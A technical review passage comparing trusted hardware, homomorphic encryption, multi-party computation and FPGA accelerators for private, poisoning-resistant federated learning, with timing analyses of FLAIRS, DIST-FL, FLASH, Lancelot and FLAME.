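Large operators already use processor TEEs in federated learning. *DIST-FL* describes Google's Confidential Federated Computations, which runs in virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP. Google's system manages the keys to clients' encrypted data and lets only programs inside TEEs use them. It also keeps an append-only ledger, a record whose existing entries nobody can change. Meta's system, Papaya, combines updates in a TEE as they arrive, and clients can attest that TEE.

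Papaya also hides updates behind random masks. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, explain that loading large updates into an enclave can be slow and that masks can speed it up. Suppose three clients hold the values 2, 4 and 3, add the masks 37, 82 and 56, and tell only the enclave how to recreate the masks. Outside the enclave, the server adds the masked values modulo 100 and gets 84. The enclave adds the masks in the same way and gets 75. The difference is 9, the sum of the original values. This keeps almost all the data out of the enclave but, like secure aggregation, prevents filtering.

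*Private Computation Space* (Lei, Abid and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller system for agriculture. In New York, it trained a model for six months on plant images from three sites to monitor nitrogen in the soil. In California, it trained a model for ten months to predict water loss from soil and plants at ten weather stations. The clients were Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, and the aggregator ran in a protected virtual machine in the cloud. Each client checked the aggregator's fingerprint before sending its update. Changing the aggregator's program is harder as a result, because every client then needs the new fingerprint. Lei and colleagues suggest recording changes in a public log.

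The median round for the California model took 14.40 seconds with an ordinary server and 14.49 with the TEE. For the New York model, it took about 146 seconds either way. Training on the Raspberry Pis took up most of each round, so these figures are a poor measure of how fast the TEE aggregates updates.

The TEE could also add privacy noise once, to the combined model, instead of each client adding its own. Without noise, the New York model scored 0.85 out of 1 at outlining plants. It scored 0.71 with noise added in the TEE, but only 0.55 when each client added its own noise, even though the privacy guarantee was much weaker.

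The system does not filter out malicious updates. Lei and colleagues assume that farmers will not sabotage a model they use themselves, which is plausible for a small research group but not for an app that anyone can install. They also warn that recent attacks broke AMD SEV-SNP using software alone, so the cloud provider has to install security updates.

TEEs on the clients could complement a filter. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE on each device to record how the device trains its model. The server rejects an update if the record shows that someone tampered with the program or its variables. This avoids mistaking unusual but honest data for an attack, but it cannot detect data that was false before training began.

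### What a malicious host can still do

Even a TEE that keeps its contents secret depends on the operator to deliver its messages and store its saved data. *DIST-FL* shows that a malicious operator can abuse both roles, by withholding some clients' updates or by restarting the TEE from an old saved state so that it repeats a step (a rollback). Attestation does not detect either attack. The FPGA in FLAIRS does not remove the problem, because its scheduler also receives the clients' models through the operator's server.

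Both methods let the operator influence which clients take part. In one test, the operator let through only 20 updates per round instead of 50, and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 72% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.4% to 74.0% on FEMNIST, another image dataset. In another, the operator shut out every client with pictures of trucks. The CIFAR-10 model then recognised only 12.5% of trucks, little better than guessing among ten classes. The operator in this test knew which clients had such pictures, but *DIST-FL* argues that a real operator could find out by repeating rounds and watching how the model changed. The paper mentions both 30 and 1,000 rounds of training for CIFAR-10, so the exact size of these drops is uncertain.

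Withholding updates could also defeat FLAME, which relies on an honest majority. Suppose 15 of 50 clients are malicious and cooperate with the operator, who withholds 21 honest updates. That leaves 14 honest and 15 malicious updates. FLAME then requires a group of at least 15, which the malicious clients can supply.

Rollback also threatens privacy. If the operator can repeat a round with a slightly different set of clients, comparing the two results may reveal a single client's update. *DIST-FL* shows that this attack works for both plain averaging and Krum. In systems that set no minimum number of clients, the operator can also expose a client's update by letting only that one through. A minimum written into the attested program would prevent this second attack but not rollback.

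### Preventing rollback with one TEE

Takagi and Hasegawa compare several ways to prevent rollback. A TEE that never saves its state has nothing to roll back, but it loses everything if it crashes. This may be acceptable for FLAME, which needs little from earlier rounds apart from the global model. After a crash, the clients would have to attest the server again and train afresh, because sending the same updates twice could give the operator two results to compare. A separate security chip could instead count every change of state, but the TEE would have to be sure it was communicating with the chip in its own machine.

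Takagi and Hasegawa's own system uses one TEE, which asks randomly chosen clients to check its state in each round and finishes the aggregation only if they approve. A malicious operator may control some clients but cannot ensure that the TEE picks them. With suitable settings, the chance of a false state passing the check is about one in 100 million, and the extra work for each client is small and does not grow with the size of the system. They designed the system for a training method in which the privacy noise in one round depends on the noise in earlier rounds. Rollback is especially harmful there because it can expose the earlier noise.

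### Sharing the work among several servers

DIST-FL uses 2f + 1 servers, each with its own TEE, and withstands up to f malicious ones. With three servers, for example, one may be malicious. A round works as follows:

1. One server acts as leader and shares a random number, from which every server's TEE works out the same list of clients.
2. The clients train and send their encrypted updates to the servers.
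3. The leader tells the other servers which updates it has received, and they send it any that are missing.
4. Once at least f + 1 servers have confirmed, the leader's TEE combines the updates. At least one of those servers must be honest, so the leader cannot secretly leave out an update that this server received.
5. The servers record the new model and the random number for the next round in an append-only ledger, which prevents a server from going back to an earlier state.

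Google's system also has a ledger that protects against repeated aggregation, but *DIST-FL* considers the system still open to biased client selection because it does not handle withheld messages.

In the same attack tests, DIST-FL kept its normal accuracy of 86.6% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker tried to reduce participation, and recognised 84.0% of trucks when the attacker tried to exclude them. This protection works only if honest clients and servers can reach one another within seconds or minutes and the attacker does not control the whole network.

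DIST-FL's developers measured its speed on 50 cloud machines in three cities, with at most 50 clients per round. They compared it with a single TEE, a version that records every client's update in the ledger, and multi-party computation among three servers.

| System | Accuracy reached | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Single TEE | 84.2% | 1,210 |
| DIST-FL | 84% | 2,350 |
| Every update in the ledger | 33% | 2,480 |
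| Multi-party computation | 39% | 2,097 |

The first two systems had finished learning by the times shown. The developers stopped the other two early because they were progressing so slowly. DIST-FL took nearly twice as long as the single TEE, mainly because its servers have to exchange updates and agree on the result. Using eight servers instead of four made no noticeable difference. When the leader crashed in a test with nine servers, training resumed after about a second.

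Multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL with a 0.9 MB model, but took about four times as long per round with larger models. A 0.9 MB model has about 225,000 parameters, fewer than half as many as the smart-home model in the FLAME tests. *DIST-FL* does not specify which aggregation rule these timed runs used, so they do not show how the systems would compare when running FLAME. *DIST-FL* acknowledges that multi-party computation also has a security advantage. It does not rely on TEEs, so a rollback or a flaw in the processor's protection cannot expose the updates, although servers could still expose them by pooling their shares.

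## The case for speeding up the cryptography

Another option is to keep every update encrypted on the server and build hardware that speeds up the encryption. A server chip that handles only ciphertexts cannot reveal an update, so clients would not have to attest it or worry about side channels. Hardware has already made averaging encrypted updates fast enough for many organisations, but filtering them is still slow. *Lancelot*, a system that filters encrypted updates on GPUs, takes about nine minutes per round for ten ResNet-34 models and about four hours for 50.

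### What slows down Paillier encryption

*FLASH* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) measured how much cryptography slows FATE, a widely used framework for federated learning among organisations. The tests ran four applications on a bank's dataset of about 100,000 records, using a ten-core Intel Xeon processor. Finding the customers that two organisations have in common took 2.6 times as long with cryptography as without it, and training decision trees took 3.5 times as long. Logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, took 12 times as long when the organisations held different facts about the same customers. It took 60.7 times as long when they held the same facts about different customers, which is how data is usually divided among hospitals or phones.

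That last slowdown lengthened each pass over the data from about three seconds to three minutes. Almost all the extra time went into calculating gradients, which required multiplying encrypted matrices by readable ones. Updating the model took only 0.1 seconds. Clients that train on a readable model and encrypt only the finished update would avoid most of this work, so the 60.7-fold figure overstates the overhead of encrypted averaging.

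The four applications use nine cryptographic operations. Six use Paillier encryption: encrypting, decrypting, adding encrypted matrices, multiplying them by unencrypted numbers entry by entry, multiplying them by unencrypted matrices, and adding up encrypted statistics for decision trees. The other three use RSA, an older encryption scheme, to match customer records privately. Modular multiplication and modular exponentiation take up more than 95% of the running time of each operation.

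In the toy version of Paillier, encrypting 2 with the random number 2 means computing $16^2 \times 2^{15}$ modulo 225. The first factor is easy to compute, because $16^2$ is 1 + 2 × 15 = 31 modulo 225. The second factor, $2^{15}$, takes repeated squaring. The computer starts from 2 and three times squares the number, doubles it and reduces it modulo 225, getting 8, then 128, then 143. Multiplying 31 by 143 modulo 225 gives the ciphertext, 158.

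Exponents used in practice have at least 1,024 bits, compared with four for the exponent 15. Raising a number to such a power takes about 1,500 modular multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers. A 64-bit processor must split each of these numbers into 32 pieces, so each modular multiplication takes about 2,000 ordinary ones. Encrypting one model parameter therefore takes about three million ordinary multiplications. Adding two encrypted parameters takes one modular multiplication, or about 2,000 ordinary ones, whereas adding two unencrypted parameters takes a single addition.

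### Why FLASH uses an FPGA

Paillier suits GPUs poorly because it needs long sequences of steps on very large numbers, which the GPU has to keep in fast on-chip memory between steps. On NVIDIA's V100, each group of cores shares 96 KB of this memory, enough for only 384 numbers of 2,048 bits, so the GPU soon has to stop and exchange data with its slower external memory. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that better memory management might solve this problem, but they designed a new circuit instead.

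The first idea was to give each of the nine operations its own circuit. A large FPGA has too few multipliers for this, and each operation ran only about 50% faster on average. Most of the chip would also have been idle, because an application uses only a few of the operations at a time.

FLASH fills the FPGA with 300 identical engines for modular multiplication. Each engine performs exponentiation by sending its result back through the same circuit. A scheduler on the chip groups the engines to perform whichever operation the application needs. For Paillier encryption, one group computes the factor that contains the message, another raises the random number to a power, and a third multiplies the two results. The exponentiation takes much longer than the other two steps, so the scheduler assigns more engines to it.

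The engines also avoid division, which is slow in hardware, by using a standard method called Montgomery multiplication. To reduce 36 modulo 7 in decimal, for example, the circuit would add 14, a multiple of 7 that makes the last digit zero, and drop the zero from 50 to get 5. This differs from the correct answer, 1, by a factor of 10 modulo 7, but the circuit stores all its numbers in a form that cancels the factor. In binary, dropping zeros only requires shifting the remaining bits.

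### How much FLASH speeds up training

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that FLASH performed the nine operations 10.4 to 14.0 times as fast as the ten-core processor and 1.4 to 3.4 times as fast as an NVIDIA P4 GPU. Their detailed results include a smaller speedup over the processor, 7.7 times, for multiplying encrypted numbers by short unencrypted ones.

Whole applications sped up less, running at most 6.8 times as fast as on the processor and 2.0 times as fast as on the GPU. Five neural networks trained 4.1 to 5.4 times as fast as on the processor and 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as on the GPU. The FPGA speeds up only the cryptography, so the rest of the program takes a larger share of the running time. In one of the logistic regression tests, encrypted computation made up less than 10% of the total time after acceleration.

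Even the largest of these speed-ups, a factor of 6.8, would only reduce the worst slowdown from a factor of 60.7 to about nine. The three-minute pass over the bank's data would take about 26 seconds, compared with three seconds without encryption.

Three FPGA cards were about 2.9 times as fast as one at encrypting and decrypting, but only 1.8 times as fast at adding encrypted numbers, because coordinating the cards took up much of the time. A server that averages encrypted updates mainly does addition, so extra cards would help clients more than the server.

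Yang, Hu and Chen (2020), in *FPGA-Based Hardware Accelerator of Homomorphic Encryption for Efficient Federated Learning*, reported an even wider gap between the speedup in encryption and the speedup in training. Their FPGA encrypted data 10.6 times as fast as software and decrypted it 2.8 times as fast. During training, it cut the time spent on encryption by up to 71%, but the time for a whole iteration by no more than 26%.

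A fixed-function chip could run FLASH's design much faster than the FPGA. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used standard chip-design software to estimate that a 130 mm² chip made with 12-nanometre technology would hold 1,900 engines running at 1,120 MHz. With 6.3 times as many engines and 3.7 times the clock speed, it would be 23.6 times as fast as the FPGA. This assumes that memory could supply data fast enough to keep every engine busy. The estimate covers only modular exponentiation, so whole applications would again gain less. For the same calculation, NVIDIA's A100, a newer and much more expensive GPU than the P4, was 5.78 times as fast as the FPGA.

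Large neural networks would still be slow to encrypt. FLASH encrypts about 40,700 numbers per second with a 1,024-bit key and 6,000 with a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today. At one ciphertext per parameter, encrypting a CIFAR-10 model with 2.7 million parameters would take over a minute with the shorter key and seven and a half minutes with the longer one. Packing several parameters into each ciphertext would reduce these times, and newer encryption schemes can pack thousands.

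### Lattice-based encryption

Lattice-based schemes hide a number by adding a large multiple of a secret and a small random error. In a toy version, the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. To encrypt 2, a client picks a random number, 123, and an error, 1. It computes 123 × 7 + 1 + 100 × 2 = 1,062, which is 62 modulo 1,000, and sends the pair (62, 123). Anyone who knows the secret can subtract 123 × 7 from 62 to get 201, then divide by 100 and round to 2. Without the error, an attacker who knew one number that a client had encrypted could easily work out the secret.

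Two other clients encrypt 4 and 3 as (804, 58) and (472, 310). The server adds the three pairs and gets (338, 491). Subtracting 491 × 7 from 338 gives 901 modulo 1,000, which rounds to 9, the sum of the three numbers. The errors add up too, but their total is still too small to affect the rounding.

Real schemes replace each of these numbers with a polynomial with thousands of coefficients, so one ciphertext can carry thousands of parameters. They also allow a limited number of multiplications, each of which makes the errors grow. Their arithmetic suits GPUs better than Paillier's does, because software can split large coefficients into short numbers and process them independently.

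*FedBit* speeds up this kind of encryption with an FPGA for each client and packs more than one parameter into each coefficient. In decimal, three clients could write the pairs (111, 63), (240, 216) and (9, 0) as 1110063, 2400216 and 90000. The total is 3600279, which splits into the two sums, 360 and 279. The spare digits prevent one sum from spilling into the other. The parameters must be whole numbers of limited size, so clients first round them, to 12 bits in the most accurate version.

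FedBit, running on an FPGA, encrypted a CIFAR-10 model in 0.42 seconds, compared with 1,643 seconds for BatchCrypt, which packs parameters into Paillier ciphertexts. The gap reflects differences in encryption scheme, packing and hardware. On an ordinary processor, FedBit took about 11 seconds, so the FPGA made encryption about 26 times faster.

FedBit cut a client's whole round from 21.31 to 9.26 seconds for CIFAR-10, a speed-up of 2.3 times. It cut the round from 21.29 to 9.88 seconds for CIFAR-100 and from 1.08 to 0.94 seconds for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Encryption now takes up only 4.5% of the CIFAR-10 round, so a faster chip would make almost no further difference. FedBit's circuit runs on a data-centre card, which hospitals could install but phone users could not. All clients also share one secret key, so one malicious client could decrypt every update that the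 server passed to it.

### Accelerating the server

In *FPGA Acceleration of Homomorphic Encryption Assisted Federated Learning*, Aboelenien, Alsharkawy and colleagues (2026) put the FPGA on the server instead. Their framework, built at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lets clients encrypt data with ordinary software and send it to the FPGA, which adds and multiplies the ciphertexts.

The FPGA multiplied two lattice-based ciphertexts in 4.46 milliseconds, compared with 10.41 and 14.74 for two software libraries. With encryption, decryption, data transfer and conversion to the FPGA's format included, the reported times add up to about 13 milliseconds for squaring one encrypted vector on the FPGA, compared with about 20 using the slower library. For addition, the FPGA saved at most 0.2 milliseconds per operation, while converting the data took 3.8. Sending ciphertexts to this FPGA for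 a single addition would therefore take longer than adding them in software.

For federated learning, Aboelenien and colleagues switched to Paillier because averaging needs only addition and they consider the scheme less demanding. With three clients and LeNet-5, a small image network, the FPGA took 1.476 milliseconds to average each encrypted parameter, 123 times as long as the 0.012 milliseconds an ordinary processor took without encryption. LeNet-5 has about 62,000 parameters, so averaging would take about 91 seconds per round instead of 0.7. But 0.012 milliseconds is a long time to average three numbers, so more efficient software for unencrypted averaging would probably widen the gap.

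The paper's measurements suggest that Paillier was the wrong choice. The FPGA adds two lattice-based ciphertexts, each with 4,096 coefficients, in 0.03 milliseconds. If every coefficient carried one parameter, averaging would be hundreds of times faster per parameter than with the Paillier circuit, even counting the time for the conversions.

FLASH, FedBit and the Karlsruhe framework all average updates without checking them for backdoors.

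### Filtering encrypted updates

Comparing updates requires multiplying encrypted numbers by each other, which Paillier does not allow. Lattice-based schemes allow it, but are slow. *FAME* (Xu, Kannan and Prasanna, 2025) presents an FPGA accelerator for multiplying encrypted matrices, an operation that could compute all of FLAME's dot products at once. The paper describes the heavy computation such operations require as a major barrier to using homomorphic encryption in practice. Comparing the sizes of encrypted numbers is harder still, because each comparison uses up several of the limited number of multiplications available.

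*Lancelot* avoids encrypted comparisons by adding a trusted organisation, the key generation centre, which holds the only decryption key. A round works as follows:

1. The clients encrypt their models and send them to the server.
2. The server computes the squared distance between every two models without decrypting them.
3. The key centre decrypts these distances, sorts them and chooses which clients to accept.
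4. It sends the server an encrypted list with a 1 for each accepted client and a 0 for each rejected one.
5. The server multiplies each model by its entry in the list and adds up the results, still encrypted.
6. The key centre decrypts the combined model and sends it to the clients.

Suppose three honest clients send the purple-car updates (0.2, 0.1), (0.4, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.0), and an attacker sends (0.3, −6.0). The key centre sees squared distances of 0.02 to 0.08 between the honest clients, and of 34.82 to 37.22 between each honest client and the attacker. It returns the encrypted list (1, 1, 1, 0). The server uses the list to drop the attacker's update without learning whose it was.

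The table shows the times for ResNet-34, which has 21 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Krum picks the single model closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum picks several. The median rule picks clients whose distances are near the middle.

| Rule | Clients | Readable models (s) | Encrypted, standard library (s) | Encrypted, Lancelot (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 30 | 11,560 | 548 |
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 41 | 334,631 | 14,185 |
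| Median | 100 | 81 | 952,216 | 44,624 |

Lancelot is 21 to 24 times as fast as the standard library in these tests, and almost all the gain comes from its GPUs. It also includes two improvements to the encryption method. One postpones a clean-up step that normally follows each multiplication, so the server performs it once on the sum of the products instead of on each product. The other performs several rearrangements of the encrypted data in parallel. With ten clients, the two improvements together reduced the time from 560 seconds to 548.

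Lancelot's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs of clients, at 9 to 12 seconds per pair. Scaled to 32 clients and ResNet-18, a round would take about 50 minutes. For the same task, Private FLAME and Krum on secret shares take about four hours, and ABBR, which shortens the updates before comparing them, takes 133 seconds. Over 200 rounds, the maximum in Lancelot's tests, the total delay would be about 30 hours for ten hospitals and about 33 days for 50.

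The key centre is a serious weakness in Lancelot. It learns how far apart the clients' models are and which ones the filter rejects. If the server gave it a copy of a client's encrypted model, the centre could decrypt that too. Lancelot therefore depends on two organisations not working together, much as private FLAME does.

Krum also creates a privacy risk because it selects only one client's model, which the key centre then decrypts and distributes as the "combined" model. The recipients do not know whose model it is, but they can search it for traces of training data. Multi-Krum reduces this risk by averaging several models.

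### Hardware for secure multi-party computation

Patel, Wolfe and colleagues published an FPGA design for speeding up secure multi-party computation in *Arithmetic and Boolean secret sharing MPC on FPGAs in the data center* (2020), so Li and colleagues were wrong to write in 2023 that nobody had used FPGAs for this. *Enabling secure multi-party computation with FPGAs in the datacenter*, a thesis from Boston University, describes an FPGA system for three servers that needed at least ten times fewer computing resources than the original software, and compares it with earlier FPGA designs for garbled circuits. With three servers, secret-sharing protocols can multiply without the triples that take up most of private FLAME's setup, but the clients need a third operator that will not collude with the others.

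More recent hardware speeds up function secret sharing, which splits a calculation between two servers instead of splitting only the data. Suppose the servers need to know whether a hidden number, 4, is less than 5. They add a random mask, 37, and both see the result, 41. Each server has a key that hides half of a test for whether a number is less than 42, which is 5 plus the mask. Applying the keys to 41 might give 63 and 38, which add to 1 modulo 100, meaning yes. Each comparison takes only one exchange of messages, but each key works only once.

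These keys take up a lot of space. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, cite 17.1 GB for one query to BERT-Base, a small language model. An earlier accelerator called DFA placed a trusted module beside the GPU in each server to generate the keys on the spot, which cut the traffic to 0.1 GB and the response time from 18.8 seconds to 1.42. Xue and colleagues extend the design to servers that tamper with the computation. They estimate a response time of 3.83 seconds from a performance model based on DFA, not from measurements on a finished chip.

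The same idea could help with filtering, although Xue and colleagues designed their system for running trained models. Their modules also generate Beaver triples without sending them over the network, so trusted modules could eliminate most of private FLAME's setup phase. The online phase would still take over an hour with 32 clients and ResNet-18, unless the hardware sped that up too.

However, a module that generates the masks can also remove them. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that function secret sharing therefore adds no formal confidentiality in their main design over letting the module calculate on the readable numbers. Calculating directly would take almost exactly as long as the main design, at 3.82 seconds. Clients who trust such a module could let it run the filter on readable updates, as FLAIRS does. *KORD* (2026) instead uses two chips that attest each other and generate the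 keys together, which avoids relying on a single party to supply them.

*A Smartnic-Based Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning* (Zang, Fei and colleagues, 2022) presents an FPGA network card that decrypts the updates, averages them, adds noise and encrypts the result. The card aggregated updates about 2.5 times as fast as a system with homomorphic encryption and reduced traffic by about 60%. It does not filter the updates, and clients have to trust it with readable data.

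### Dedicated encryption chips

Fixed-function chips could also speed up fully homomorphic encryption, which a server needs for filtering. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues list several such designs, including F1, BTS and CraterLake. FLASH's simulated chip would not help, because its engines are built for Paillier and RSA.

A chip would have to be about eight times as fast as Lancelot's GPUs to filter 50 ResNet-34 models in half an hour, the longest typical round for phones. It would have to be over 20 times as fast to match ABBR with 32 clients and ResNet-18. The random projection that Qin, Yang and Tang combined with homomorphic encryption could save as much time without a new chip.

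## How much of the speed-up is due to the FPGA, and whether it holds at scale

FLAIRS aggregates 50 CIFAR-10 models 507 times as fast as private FLAME, but the FPGA accounts for a factor of only 1.7. The remaining factor of 292 comes from processing readable updates in trusted hardware, which other fast TEEs could also do. Adding clients also slows FLAIRS more than expected from its design. With 100 clients and the small smart-home model, it was slower than FLAME running in unprotected software.

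### Splitting the 507-fold speed-up

Aggregating 50 CIFAR-10 models took private FLAME 766.12 seconds, plain FLAME 2.62 and FLAIRS 1.51. Dropping two-party computation and working on readable updates therefore made aggregation 292 times as fast (766.12 / 2.62), and moving the plain algorithm to the FPGA made it another 1.7 times as fast (2.62 / 1.51). Of the 764.6 seconds that FLAIRS saves over private FLAME, 763.5 come from dropping two-party computation and 1.1 from the FPGA.

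Li and colleagues mention the 2.62 seconds as further evidence for FPGAs, but for their headline figures they compare FLAIRS only with private FLAME. The table shows the same split for all five of their tests, using the times Nguyen and colleagues published for plain and private FLAME.

| Task | Clients | Plain FLAME (s) | FLAIRS (s) | Gain from dropping two-party computation | Gain from the FPGA |
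|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-Traffic | 10 | 0.07 | 0.081 | 1,500× | 0.9× |
| IoT-Traffic | 50 | 0.69 | 0.705 | 390× | 1.0× |
| IoT-Traffic | 100 | 2.1 | 3.035 | 420× | 0.7× |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.263 | 420× | 1.2× |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2.62 | 1.512 | 292× | 1.7× |

A gain below 1 means the FPGA was slower than plain software, and 1.7 is the best of the five results. The published times for private FLAME probably leave out most of the work of making triples. If so, the gain from dropping two-party computation is even larger, but the gain from the FPGA is the same.

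The FPGA was not faster at comparing updates, which is the heaviest part of the work. Plain FLAME computed the cosine distances between 50 CIFAR-10 models in 0.80 seconds, while FLAIRS took 1.24 seconds for the distances and norms together. FLAIRS made up the time in clipping and averaging, which took 0.26 seconds, while the software took 1.82 seconds for those two steps and the norms.

That is slow for a modern processor. The 50 updates contain 135 million numbers, or about 540 MB, which a server can read from memory in well under a tenth of a second. Better code could probably finish these steps in a fraction of the time, faster than the FPGA. Nguyen and colleagues describe the servers for their private runs but not for the plain ones, so it is unclear which hardware took 2.62 seconds.

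The circuit could also be faster. It performed about 2.7 billion multiplications per second for the distances, or nine per clock cycle, and large FPGAs have thousands of multipliers. The program and the circuit both left most of their hardware idle, so the factor of 1.7 is weak evidence about which kind of chip is better for the job.

### What other trusted hardware could achieve

If most of the gain comes from trusting hardware, any fast TEE might provide it. With the highest overhead Casella measured for Intel TDX, a factor of about 1.5, plain FLAME would take 3.9 seconds for 50 CIFAR-10 models and still be 195 times as fast as private FLAME.

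The best argument for the FPGA is that this overhead should be included in the processors' time and that FPGAs have more parallelism to exploit. Compared with the 3.9 seconds that include the overhead, FLAIRS would be 2.6 times as fast instead of 1.7. A larger chip could run more stages at once, and several chips could share the work.

But FPGAs need protection as well. Encrypting everything that passes through the cloud provider's own circuit could double the running time to about three seconds. A confidential GPU is also highly parallel and well suited to computing the distances.

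Nobody appears to have published a comparison of FLAME on an attested FPGA, a confidential processor and a confidential GPU, with equally careful programming for each. Such a comparison would show how much of the speed-up is due to the FPGA and, if the tests went up to at least several hundred clients, whether it holds at scale. All three should start from the same encrypted updates, so that the times include decryption. Li and colleagues did not test FLAME in a processor TEE.

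### Whether the running time grows in proportion to the number of clients

Li and colleagues describe the time for computing cosine distances as proportional to the number of clients, n, because each update passes through a chain of stages only once. However, the published times grew faster than n over the range they tested.

| Part of the computation | From 10 to 50 clients | From 50 to 100 clients |
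|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number of clients | 5× | 2× |
| Growth in the number of pairs | 27× | 4.0× |
| Norms and cosine distances, IoT-Traffic | 8.5× | 4.6× |
| Aggregation, IoT-Traffic | 14× | 3.9× |
| Norms and cosine distances, CIFAR-10 | 5.9× | no result |
| Aggregation, CIFAR-10 | 6.4× | no result |
| HDBSCAN, both tasks | 97× | 7.9× |

The time to compute distances grew more slowly than the number of pairs between 10 and 50 clients, but slightly faster between 50 and 100, where the chain no longer gave a scaling advantage.

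A shortage of stages explains much of this. Each stage has to store a whole update in on-chip memory, and the FPGAs in Amazon's older F1 servers had at most about 48 MB of it, enough for four CIFAR-10 updates or 23 smart-home updates. Comparing 50 CIFAR-10 updates in a single pass would take 49 stages and about 530 MB.

Suppose the circuit has 20 stages. With 10 clients, it reads each update once, for a total of 10 reads. With 50 clients, it reads all 50 updates in the first pass, the remaining 30 in the second and the last 10 in the third, for a total of 90 reads. With 100 clients, it needs five passes and 300 reads. The number of reads grows 9-fold from 10 to 50 clients and 3.3-fold from 50 to 100. With fewer stages, the growth comes closer to quadratic.

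However, a shortage of stages cannot explain the whole 4.6-fold increase. Even a circuit with a single stage would need only about four times as many reads for 100 clients as for 50. The CIFAR-10 results are also puzzling. Each stage needs five times as much memory for these updates, yet the time grew almost in proportion to the number of clients. Li and colleagues say that the number of stages depends on the device, the number of clients and the size of the model, so they may have built a different circuit for each test.

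Aggregation only scales and adds up the accepted updates, so the time it takes should be proportional to n. But for the smart-home model, the time nearly quadrupled when the number of clients doubled. Aggregating 100 smart-home updates took 0.94 seconds, while aggregating 50 CIFAR-10 updates, with 2.7 times as much data in total, took 0.26 seconds. This looks like an implementation flaw that a better circuit could avoid.

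By a rough extrapolation, a round with 1,000 clients would take about five minutes for the smart-home model (207 seconds for the distances, 94 for aggregation and 12 for clustering) and about ten minutes for the CIFAR-10 model. This assumes that the time for distances and aggregation keeps growing with the square of the number of clients, and the time for clustering with its cube. If the time for distances and aggregation grew only in proportion to the number of clients, either model would take about 42 seconds. The ten-minute figure is particularly uncertain because it is extrapolated from a test with only 50 clients, and the CIFAR-10 times had grown almost linearly up to that point.

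At five minutes, FLAIRS would still be much faster than private FLAME, which would take about a day for the smart-home model if its time also grew with the square of n. But plain software would probably take no more than three and a half minutes. Its time tripled between 50 and 100 clients, while FLAIRS took 4.3 times as long. With 5,000 clients, the upper end of the typical range for phones, FLAIRS would take about two and a half hours on the same assumptions.

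A server could avoid this growth by filtering clients in separate groups. Ten groups of 100 would take about 30 seconds with the smart-home model. But an attacker would then need a majority in only one group to get malicious updates accepted there. If 40% of the 1,000 clients were malicious and the server assigned them to groups at random, each group would have about a 1% chance of a malicious majority, and roughly one round in ten would contain such a group.

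### What the timings leave out

The published running times appear to omit several steps:

- **Uploads.** Each client has to send its model over its own connection, and the server has to receive all of them. At 12.5 Gbit/s, the network speed of Amazon's single-FPGA server, 540 MB takes about 0.35 seconds.
- **Decryption and re-encryption.** The scheduler probably needs about a second to do this for 50 CIFAR-10 models.
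- **Attestation and key exchange.** Organisations that take part in every round can do this once. Phones usually take part in only a few rounds, so most of the phones in each round would be new and would have to attest the server first. They could do so before or during training, when it would not delay aggregation.
- **Loading the circuit.** This took about six seconds on an F1 server. It hardly matters if the circuit stays in place, but swapping three circuits in and out during a round would add almost 20 seconds.

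The transfer time that Li and colleagues do include hardly grew with the number of clients, so it probably reflects a fixed delay for starting the transfer. On a cloud server with a separate FPGA card, the transfer time would grow with the amount of data.

With uploads and encryption work included, the FPGA takes about 2.9 seconds to process 50 CIFAR-10 models, up from 1.5. A processor TEE also has to receive and decrypt the models, but it does not have to re-encrypt them for another chip. It would take about 3.5 seconds in total if its protection did not slow the computation, and 4.8 seconds if the computation took 1.5 times as long. The FPGA would then be only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast.

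Using several FPGAs would probably help less than Li and colleagues predict. They expect m chips to give a speed-up of almost m, but they did not measure it. If eight FPGAs split the distance calculations and aggregation perfectly, the circuits' time for 50 CIFAR-10 models would fall from 1.5 to 0.2 seconds. The scheduler would still need about a second for decryption and re-encryption, so the whole aggregation would be less than twice as fast. For the system to benefit from more chips, the circuits would have to decrypt the clients' models themselves.

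### Aggregation in a whole round

How much aggregation time matters depends on how long the rest of the round takes. Suppose 50 phones train a CIFAR-10 model. They take 20 seconds to download it, four minutes to train it and 40 seconds to upload the results, so the server waits 300 seconds before it can aggregate. The table compares five ways of running FLAME. The time for ABBR, the protocol that shortens updates before comparing them, is an estimate from its results with 32 and 64 clients.

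| Method | Aggregation (s) | Whole round (s) | Aggregation's share | 1,000 rounds (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIRS | 1.5 | 301.5 | 0.5% | 3.5 |
| Plain FLAME with TDX | 4 | 304 | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| ABBR | 100 | 400 | 25% | 4.6 |
| Private FLAME, as published | 766 | 1,066 | 72% | 12.3 |
| Private FLAME, with triples | 10,000 | 10,300 | 97% | 119 |

Switching from private FLAME to any of the first three methods saves days or months, but switching from a protected processor to FLAIRS saves 2.5 seconds per round, or about 42 minutes over 1,000 rounds. Ordinary variation in how quickly phones respond would probably hide the difference. Even ABBR, which requires no trusted hardware, would lengthen the training run by only about a day.

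The FPGA would save a larger share of each round if the rest of the round were short. If a few well-connected organisations trained for only ten seconds per round, cutting aggregation from four seconds to 1.5 would shorten the round from 14 seconds to 11.5, a saving of 18%. But private filtering with few clients is fast on any trusted hardware, so the saving in practice would be smaller.

Aggregation time also matters more with large groups of clients. If FLAIRS needed ten minutes to aggregate 1,000 CIFAR-10 models, a five-minute round would take 15 minutes. A faster circuit would be most useful at this scale, but Li and colleagues tested no more than 100 clients.

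### Memory for large models

A model with a billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 32 bits per parameter. The server has to keep all the updates until the filter has accepted or rejected them, so the memory it needs grows with the number of clients.

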